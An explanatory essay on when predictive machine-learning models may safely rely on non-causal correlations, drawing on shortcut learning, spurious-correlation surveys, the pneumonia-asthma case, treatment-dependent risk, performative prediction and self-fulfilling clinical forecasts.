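# When a predictive model may rely on statistical correlations

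## What does it mean for a model to rely on a correlation, and what makes one misleading?

A predictive model is a function that takes known facts about a case, called inputs, and estimates something unknown, called the outcome. For example, a bank enters an applicant's income and payment history and gets a probability of default, and a hospital enters an X-ray and gets a probability of pneumonia. In machine learning, developers gather past cases whose outcomes they know (the training data), and a computer searches for a function that reproduces those outcomes from the inputs.

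The search finds correlations. In the narrow sense, a correlation is a coefficient that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use a broader sense, in which two variables correlate when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their example is the café terraces of Montréal, which fill up as the weather warms until every table is taken, after which more warmth makes no difference. A straight line describes this relationship badly, but the temperature still carries information about how full the terraces are.

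Predictive models mostly use correlations without establishing whether they are causal, and many of these models work well. The question is when this is acceptable and when it goes wrong.

### How fitting picks up correlations

To fit, or train, a model, the computer starts with a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set more or less arbitrarily. It runs the training cases through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. It repeats this cycle, often a very large number of times. No step depends on why an input is correlated with the outcome. An input ends up with weight if using it removes some of the error that the other inputs leave.

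A model relies on a correlation between an input and an outcome when its output changes with the input and the accuracy of that output depends on the correlation continuing to hold.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example in which a model predicts an outcome mostly from its effect and gives little weight to its cause. The cause varies randomly with variance σ². The outcome equals the cause plus random noise of the same variance, and the effect equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. The linear model that predicts the outcome most accurately on data of this kind gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). At σ² = 10, these weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The effect is then a close copy of the outcome, and adding it to a model that uses only the cause cuts the average squared error from 10 to about 0.9.

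The model fitted at σ² = 10 can predict badly when the setting changes. At σ² = 20 the best weights are already different, at 0.05 for the cause and 0.95 for the effect. If something interferes with the effect and fixes it at a million, the model predicts an outcome of roughly 909,000, whatever the true outcome is. A model that used only the cause, with a weight of 1, would predict as well as before. Fitting does not distinguish causal features, which influence the outcome, from anti-causal features, which the outcome influences, as a disease influences its symptoms.

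The training data seldom determine which function the computer will find. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the search finds.

### Five sources of correlation

Sorting correlations by origin requires a definition of cause. *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values, with everything else held constant, changes how likely B is. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* describes Reichenbach's common cause principle, which gives three explanations for why two variables depend on each other: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a third variable causes both. Selection and chance are two other sources of correlation.

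Drought predicts poor harvests because it causes them, since lack of water stunts crops. Fever predicts influenza in the opposite direction. The infection causes the fever, and lowering the temperature does not remove the virus.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* includes the standard example of a correlation produced by a third variable, the link between yellow fingers and cancer. Smoking stains fingers and causes cancer, so yellow fingers predict cancer, but scrubbing smokers' hands would not change the cancer rate. Smoking here is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Among smokers alone, or among non-smokers alone, the link between yellow fingers and cancer disappears.

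Selection is a less familiar source of misleading correlations. *Causal discovery and inference* gives a hypothetical case in which sex and intelligence are unrelated in the population, but only the most intelligent women attend graduate school, while men of a wider range of intelligence do. Sex and intelligence will then correlate in data on graduate students. They correlate because both affect who gets into the sample, even though neither influences the other and no third variable drives both. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) distinguishes this from confounding in the way most epidemiologists now do. Confounding comes from a shared cause, while selection bias comes from looking only at cases picked by a shared effect.

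Variables can also correlate by chance. Bell and Wang give the example of the phase of the moon and air quality, which correlate in one small sample but not in a new one. In small samples, chance correlations can be much stronger than people expect. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables. With 15 observations, the correlations that passed the usual significance test by chance had coefficients of about 0.5 to 0.75, which most readers would call strong. With 100 observations, they were about 0.2 to 0.25.

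(Definitions can also produce correlations. A country's output for the year correlates with its output in January because the first figure contains the second. Little hangs on such cases here.)

### A useful correlation that is not causal

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but that does not necessarily make it a bad basis for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the peak brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon's phase. Neither causes the other, since draining a bay would not darken the sky and floodlights would not move the sea, so the correlation is spurious. Yet it reflects a stable fact of nature, and they note that a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

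The largest tides come at both new moon and full moon, on the darkest and brightest nights of the month, and the smallest tides come in between. A straight line relating moonlight to tide size would miss most of this relationship. A model flexible enough to fit a curve would capture it, and the extra complexity would improve its predictions.

Brightness is a proxy here, which means it is a measured variable that stands in for one missing from the data, the phase of the moon. It would stop working if the town put a street lamp beside the light meter. Someone relying on the model would want to know about the lamp, but wouldn't need a theory of gravitation.

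### Cows, camels and the background

A well-known example of a misleading correlation is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network reaches a low training error by sorting green scenes from beige ones, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training data but fails under conditions the developer cares about.

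Nobody ran that experiment, but the story is based on something similar. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed photographs of cows, but not camels, that recognition software handled well in pasture and badly on a beach. They also measured the problem with camera traps, which are automatic cameras fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. Their classifier got 19.06% of new images wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at other locations. A setting from which data come, such as one camera site or one hospital, is called a domain, and a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The classifier's in-domain accuracy was therefore about 81% and its out-of-domain accuracy about 59%. Backgrounds may not explain the whole gap, because light, camera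 angle and the mix of animals also vary from site to site.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses artificially generated pictures to isolate the effect of the background. In one training set 97% of the bulldogs are in a desert, in another 87% are, and no other breed appears there. In the test pictures, the Labradors are in the desert instead. A standard image network with ordinary training got 72% of these test pictures right and 47% on the hardest arrangement, where guessing among the four breeds would give 25%. The network had evidently learned something about dogs as well as a good deal about scenery, so reliance on a correlation is a matter of degree.

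Lynch and colleagues say that relying on a picture's background is not always bad, since people also use context to recognise things. They call it harmful when the background alone is enough to make the model report an animal that isn't in the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In their example, cows stand on green ground in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another, and this variation is the warning sign. A stable correlation stays the same across all the domains in which the model will be used.

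Under both accounts, a model can sometimes rely on the background without a problem. Software that relies on grass works fine for a farmer with a camera over one green field, but not for a zoo. The term "misleading correlation" better captures what the accounts share. It means a correlation that makes the model's output wrong or harmful for the use to which someone puts it. Such a correlation can be real. Hospital records show one between asthma and survival from pneumonia, and it would still mislead a doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of it.

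### Four grounds for rejecting a correlation

Researchers call correlations spurious for many reasons, and Bell and Wang counted them. They searched an academic database for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", with at least one citation and a freely available text, and found 713. They drew 200 at random and kept 49 after removing irrelevant papers and weak preprints. They then added 16 frequently cited papers from bibliographies. Each of them coded these 65 papers independently, and they then compared notes and agreed on a list of categories. With a research assistant, they applied the list to the remaining 513 papers, which added 222 for a total of 287. One paper can give several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

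| Ground | What researchers ask of the model | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Use correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Use correlations that bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Avoid socially or ethically harmful correlations | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Use correlations a person would use | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | Avoid correlations that are not causal | 12 | 4% |

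In the last row, only one paper in twenty-five uses "spurious" in its textbook sense. The other rows call for some caution, because the authors derived the four grounds from the first 65 papers and then sorted the rest under them. They looked for new grounds, but a reader who expects four categories tends to fit papers into them. The search terms also limit the sample to people who already worry about the problem. Neither limitation much weakens the finding about causation.

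Each ground has a gap in it, according to Bell and Wang, and the gap is always something the researcher has to supply.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, and the task often comes from the list of labels someone happened to choose. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, an angler holds up a fish, and the correct label is "tench". ImageNet has labels for scuba divers and sturgeon but none for anglers or people, so the angler counts as irrelevant background. If the task were to say what is happening in the photograph, the angler would be the main thing in it. The relevance of flowers in pictures of insects also depends on the task, though some researchers have called them spurious because a flower is not part of an insect.

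Researchers who judge a correlation by its generalizability ask that it hold "in general" or in "real-world scenarios", but rarely specify which scenarios. No correlation can hold in all of them, because one can always describe a population in which it is absent or reversed, such as a country where cows live on sand or a planet whose moon gives no light. Bell and Wang draw an analogy with Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, a result about search methods, and conclude that requiring success under every possible distribution would make every correlation spurious. Requiring success only under "natural" shifts still leaves open which shifts to include, since a classifier may work on photographs from the next city and fail on those from another continent.

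A standard of human-likeness requires knowing how humans perform the task. Most psychological evidence on perception comes from Western, educated, rich societies, and some findings about vision differ substantially in other populations. Developers also often want a machine to outperform people, and limiting a diagnostic system to the clues a radiologist uses would defeat part of the purpose of building it.

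Researchers disagree about what counts as harm. In a popular dataset of celebrity faces, gender is strongly correlated with blond hair, since 95% of the blond people are women. Researchers treat a hair-colour model's use of gender as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm. They find that a true and stable correlation does cause harm when models detect abusive messages. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group does predict abuse, but a filter that relies on this correlation will block innocent messages by and about members of those groups.

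A chest X-ray model that relied on a metal token in the corner of the image arguably fails on all four grounds, which may be why researchers seldom have to say which one they mean. The abuse filter and the superhuman diagnostician show that a model can fail on some of these grounds but not others.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That seems right about how the word is used, but too strong about the problem itself. People choose the task, the population and the harms that matter. After that, whether a correlation holds in that population and whether using it produces those harms are factual questions, and a developer can be wrong about both. The survey does establish that whether a correlation is spurious depends on its use, so calling it spurious without naming the use is incomplete.

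### Should one word be allowed to predict the answer?

Among researchers who work on language, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position. They argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as one word, and the right answer is spurious. If there are two possible answers, the presence of any one word should leave the odds at 50:50. They call a task with this property a competency problem.

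Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviews that contain it are usually favourable, but a competent reader knows that it also occurs in negations, in sarcasm and in sentences like "amazing that anyone paid for this", and so reads the rest. Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. But a dataset in which the word alone is enough to predict the label cannot test whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

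They also use a simple model of human bias to explain why such datasets are so common. Suppose a person building a dataset draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but discards each unfavourable example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Among examples with the word, all the favourable ones are kept but only a fraction 1 − r of the unfavourable ones, so the favourable share becomes 1/(2 − r). That share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5, and when r = 1 every example with the word is favourable.

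Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. The favourable share stays at 1/(2 − r) while the random noise around it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so smaller biases become detectable. The favourable share for a word that occurs n times must exceed ½ + z/(2√n) to count as more than chance, where z sets how strict the test is. With a strict value of z = 5, the share must exceed 75% for a word that occurs 100 times, but only 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times. A weak bias of r = 0.1 produces a share of 52.6%, which is detectable only in the larger dataset.

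Gardner and colleagues ran this kind of test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Far more words failed the test than earlier studies had flagged, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". They then fed a trained model single words with no context. For each of the three answers, the average probability the model gave that answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with it than for the 50 least associated. The gap was 2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size. These results fit the theory, but the two models also differed in design. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledge that one-word inputs are so unnatural that they may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

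In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) accepts the insight behind this but rejects the standard. He builds a toy language in which every sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "was not") and a description ("delicious", "greasy"). Only the linking phrase and the description determine whether the sentence is favourable. He then asks under what conditions none of the three parts would predict this by itself.

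Suppose a grammar generates sentences that begin with a subject, pizza or sushi, and then express praise or complaint. It pairs pizza with praise and sushi with complaint with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and produces the two opposite pairings with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α = 0.6, 80% of pizza sentences are favourable, so "pizza" predicts praise even though the word itself does not make a sentence favourable. The correlation disappears only when α = 0.

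The other two parts, the linking phrase and the description, are harder to make uninformative. A favourable sentence can take the plain form ("was delicious") or the negated one ("wasn't disappointing"), and so can an unfavourable one ("was disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). Suppose people use the plain form 90% of the time in both cases. Then "was" and "wasn't" are uninformative, but words like "delicious" occur in 90% of favourable sentences and 10% of unfavourable ones. Both parts are uninformative only if the plain form has a probability of exactly one half in each case. Happy customers would have to write that the food wasn't disappointing as often as that it was delicious. Real speakers don't do this, so the correlations arise even when the data are collected without bias. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects the ideal dataset to be vanishingly rare.

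His second objection matters more for deciding what a model may safely use. The strict standard treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike, but a favourable sentence usually stays favourable when "pizza" is replaced with "movie", and does not when "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". A town might easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one where "amazing" is an insult. Counting cannot reveal this difference. Even in the perfectly balanced toy language, where no single part predicts the verdict, changing the description still flips it. Recognising the difference requires knowing how the words affect the verdict. Eisenstein doubts that anybody will write down a complete causal model of a language, but partial knowledge is often enough, such as knowing that the verdict of a film review should not depend on which actors it mentions.

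He points out a gap in his own approach. Negation words affect meaning, so they pass a causal test, yet one of the findings that first alarmed language researchers was that a model treated "not" as a sign of contradiction.

This dispute is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want a test that a machine cannot pass without understanding, so it makes sense for them to remove every easy clue. Their standard is too strict for deciding whether to use a model, because almost every input of almost every working model would fail it. Eisenstein's view is more useful for that decision. Eisenstein argues that correlations between single inputs and outcomes are nearly unavoidable, that most are harmless, and that identifying the dangerous ones takes knowledge of the subject.

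Interpretable machine learning is the field that builds models whose own form lets a person see how each input affects the output. Many of its researchers hold roughly the view that a model may compute a function as complex as the data will support, provided the correlations it uses do not mislead in the setting where people use it. On this view, a network with millions of weights may be acceptable when a two-line rule that sorts animals by the colour of the ground is not, because the rule relies on a misleading correlation.

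## Does it matter what the prediction is used for?

The correlation between asthma and survival from pneumonia comes from a mid-1990s research project on whether machine learning could help hospitals decide whom to admit. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, whose models estimated each pneumonia patient's probability of dying. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and often safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

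### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On another dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

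The researchers also tried a method that produces a list of if-then rules. It predicted less accurately, but anybody could read the list. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the rule. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls them saying it was probably a true pattern. They explained that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, and this works so well that fewer of them die. The explanation rests on clinical judgement, because to measure how asthmatic patients fare without such care, a hospital would have to withhold it from some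 of them, which would be unethical.

If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home the patients whom doctors had been rushing into intensive care. Testing the models on more patients from the same records could not have revealed this danger, because those patients had received the same care. A model that used the asthma pattern would look better on such a test.

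The researchers were sure that the networks had picked up the pattern too. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also get prompt and aggressive treatment. A network would then treat pregnancy as protective, and its predictions would favor sending pregnant women home. Nobody on the project could check the networks for such patterns, so the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, but as one negative weight that a person could see and change.

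### Curves that a doctor can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.02. It covers 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, and about 11% of the patients died. In a generalized additive model, each input has its own curve. To score a patient, one reads off the height of every curve at that patient's value and adds the heights to a baseline. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which they draw as coloured maps. In symbols,

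log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is the baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is the map for inputs i and j. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

The curve for age is flat at about −0.25 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches about 0.35 at 86. The heights are in log odds, so the difference of 0.6 means that, all else equal, the odds of dying are about 1.8 times as high at 86 as at 50. The model has 46 such curves and ten maps. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these data.

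The new model clearly showed the asthma pattern and others that the 1990s rules had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He and his colleagues suspected that the predicted risk was lower in each case because these patients reach a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment. They wanted further investigation before anyone changed the model.

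An expert can easily change the model by deleting a curve or redrawing it, for example so that asthma raises the risk. Because Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average height over the training patients is zero, deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect inputs such as asthma in the data, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit it afterwards, rather than leave them out from the start. This is because removing an input and retraining the model changes the curves of correlated inputs. Wheezing is also among the 46 inputs, and if asthma were removed, the wheezing curve could take over part of its pattern, where an editor would be less likely to spot it.

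Deleting the asthma curve, though, makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors believed to be false. An expert can redraw the curve instead, but has to choose its height without much help from the records, because they include so few asthmatic patients who went without the special care. The edited model is safer for deciding whom to admit, but the redrawn curve is a doctor's estimate.

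### Risk under present care and risk without it

Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. His example is an insurance company that wants to know what to charge and how much to set aside for the later care of patients who survive. Asthmatic patients survive more often, so the unedited model, which includes this fact, helps the insurer make better financial decisions. The same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide whether to admit a patient or treat them at home.

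The insurer and the hospital need different quantities. Let X stand for the inputs, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. A model fitted to hospital records estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of death among patients with those inputs, given the care that such patients received. The insurer needs this probability, which *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk "under current care". The hospital needs P(Y(0) = 1 | X), where Y(0) is the outcome without intensive care. If Y(1) is the outcome with it, the effect of the care is the difference between P(Y(1) = 1 | X) and P(Y(0) = 1 | X). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation from causal inference to separate decisions based on risk from decisions based on what an intervention achieves.

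The risk under current care mixes the other two risks. Suppose hospitals give intensive care to a share e of the patients with certain inputs, and pick them on no other grounds that affect survival. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = e · P(Y(1) = 1 | X) + (1 − e) · P(Y(0) = 1 | X).

If e is close to 0, the risk under current care is nearly the same as the risk without intensive care, and a hospital can safely use the first in place of the second. If e is 1, the last term disappears, and no amount of data from these hospitals is enough to estimate the risk without intensive care. Caruana gave a simple example in the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records cannot show how those patients would do without it.

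An invented example shows how much the use of a prediction can matter. A hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, 100 of them with asthma. It gives all the asthmatic patients intensive care, and 5% of them die. Without intensive care, 25% would die. Among the other 900 patients, who get ordinary care, 10% die. A model fitted to these records forecasts, exactly correctly, a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients and a 10% risk for the rest.

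People can rely on the 5% risk of death if they don't use it to change the patients' care. An insurer can use it, since 95 of the 100 asthmatic patients will survive and need care later. So can a manager who wants to forecast next year's deaths, or a doctor telling an asthmatic patient in intensive care what her chances are.

Now the hospital adopts a triage rule and sends home everyone with a forecast below 8%. All 100 asthmatic patients go home, and 25 of them die instead of 5. The other patients stay, and 90 of them die as before. Total deaths rise from 95 to 115. The insurer's forecast is now wrong too, because it was accurate only while hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care.

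Deleting asthma from this small model would remove the misleading estimate for asthmatic patients but not replace it with their actual risk at home, which is 25%. Every patient would instead get the average risk of 9.5%. With a threshold of 8%, nobody would go home, so the harm would disappear. But a threshold of 12% would send everybody home, including the asthmatic patients.

Models now in use have similar problems. British family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The doctor wants to know the patient's risk without statins, but some people in the development data started taking them during the ten years, and the developers ignored this. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a patient's predicted risk may be low because similar patients later took the drug that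 the doctor is thinking of withholding.

Adding the treatment to the model as an input does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a New Zealand model whose inputs include the use of blood-pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 15% with the medication and 11% when they changed only that input to "no". It would still be unwise for her to stop taking the medication. The predicted risk is higher with it because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, a confounder that raises the risk by itself and that the model does not include.

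Another common approach is to fit the model only to treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had been put on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend estimating the risk separately under each option the doctor is considering. Unlike a plain forecast, this requires assuming that the records include comparable patients who received each option, and that the inputs cover whatever led doctors to choose one option over another. Data alone can rarely confirm the second assumption, except in a randomised trial. These extra assumptions are a good reason to build a plain forecast when that is all the developer needs.

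### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses two decisions about rain to explain when a forecast is enough. An official who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, but one deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

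Call the action A, the outcome Y and the payoff π(A, Y). The payoff can depend on the action in two ways, and the total effect of a small change in the action is

dπ/dA = ∂π/∂A + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂A).

The first term is the direct value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so evaluating this term requires predicting Y. The second term is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome, and evaluating it requires a causal estimate. This term is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect the weather. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero.

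Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements, which are painful and take months to recover from, so a patient who dies soon afterward has suffered for nothing. They fitted a model to the insurance claims of 65,395 older Americans who had one of these operations in 2010 and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as most at risk, about 44% did, according to the paper's table (its text gives 56%, which fits less well with the other numbers). Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

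The model can use any correlation that identifies these patients, even if nobody knows why they die, provided that the operation itself does not much alter their chance of dying within the year. To help meet this condition, Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery may have caused. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might be the ones in most pain, who would gain most from a new joint while they lived. Physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary much with predicted risk. These are only rough measures of pain, so the case for using the forecast is good but not complete.

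Hospitals admit pneumonia patients to lower their risk, so triage depends mainly on how much admission would lower it. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella also involves forecasting a risk and acting on it, but carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain. A quick test for any proposed use is whether the action would change the outcome that the model predicts. If it would, a correlation that is true and stable under the old policy may still mislead.

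Even an accurate estimate of the risk without treatment may not settle who should get help. Suppose one family has a 60% risk of becoming homeless, which a housing programme would cut to 55%, and another has a 30% risk, which it would cut to 5%. The first family has priority if the programme ranks by risk, but not if it ranks by how much it would reduce that risk. An institution that uses a risk score to rank families is choosing to put the neediest first, whether or not it says so. Liu and colleagues say there can be good reasons for that choice, but they want institutions to make it openly.

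A policy change can also make a forecast inaccurate, even if nobody uses the forecast to choose a treatment. American courts use risk scores to judge whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime before trial. If the court later introduces services that lower those risks, scores fitted to the old records will be too high. Koepke and Robinson call these "zombie predictions", a term Liu and colleagues also use.

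### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes people's response to a prediction changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Forecasts of traffic, share prices and crime can also be performative.

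In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the lowest error on a fixed population, but here the population depends on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. They distinguish two goals. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it brings about, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that it brings about itself.

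These can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same arithmetic works for a hypothetical bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the bank treated everyone alike, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. For each percentage point that the bank's forecast for a group is above 50%, the group's default rate rises by 0.2 points, and it falls by the same amount for each point below.

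The bank starts by treating everyone alike, then fits a model that forecasts that 70% of the first group will default. It charges them accordingly, and 74% default. It retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The next forecast leads to 74.96%, and the process settles on the stable model, whose forecast of 75% matches the outcome. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the forecasts account for 5 of the 75 percentage points.

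The optimal model forecasts an 83.3% default rate for the first group, of whom 76.7% then default. Although this forecast is too high, the model's average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188. The exaggerated forecast pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. In the first group, the bank gains accuracy by causing defaults. The error it minimises does not include harm to borrowers.

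Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data can move for a given change in the model's parameters. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so the models get closer if this factor is below 1. In the invented bank, each round shrinks the remaining gap to a fifth of its size, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

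With stronger feedback, retraining may have no stable forecast to converge to. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is one half or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the model forecasts a jam with certainty, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The retrained model then forecasts no jam, so drivers crowd onto the road and it jams. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever, and both are wrong every time.

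*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant designed to reach stability while protecting groups with little data.

Retraining can converge to a model that performs badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which ε is below γ/β, so retraining is guaranteed to converge, but the model it reaches has the highest error when each model is judged on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak. But to rely on this result, a developer would have to know how strong the feedback is, and they generally assume that the decision-maker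 does not know how the data respond to the model.

### Accurate because it does harm

In the asthma example, a hospital that monitored its model would eventually detect the harm, but too late for some patients. The hospital expected 5 deaths among its asthmatic patients and saw 25. The model's AUC would fall from about 0.53 to about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. It was low to begin with because asthma is the model's only input.

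*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where monitoring of this kind would give reassurance instead. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But they are the patients it helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and the centre now treats only patients who do not benefit.

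Some invented figures illustrate the effect in this hypothetical case. Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours. Among those with slow tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When everyone received radiotherapy, the groups' survival rates were 60% and 40%, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, the rates are 60% and 20%, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding radiotherapy causes a further fifth of patients with fast tumours to die within six months.

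Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it. They prove that if a treatment never hurts anyone's chances and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well or badly it predicted before. Whether it is also harmful depends on what doctors did previously. The 2023 preprint of the paper sets out the possibilities for a simple case, in which doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody and now treat one of two groups:

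| Who now gets the treatment | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | The model did harm | The model helped |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | The model did harm | The model helped |

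The top row is perhaps the hardest case for anyone who monitors models. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. The drug prevents many of the heart attacks that the model predicted, so outcomes for high-risk and low-risk patients become more alike and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this decline would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

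These results are mathematical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues did not find a hospital where this had happened. But when they simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect within ranges they considered reasonable, they found harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. For example, scores for small cell lung cancer help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether that does harm depends on how much those patients would have gained from the treatment, which the score doesn't show.

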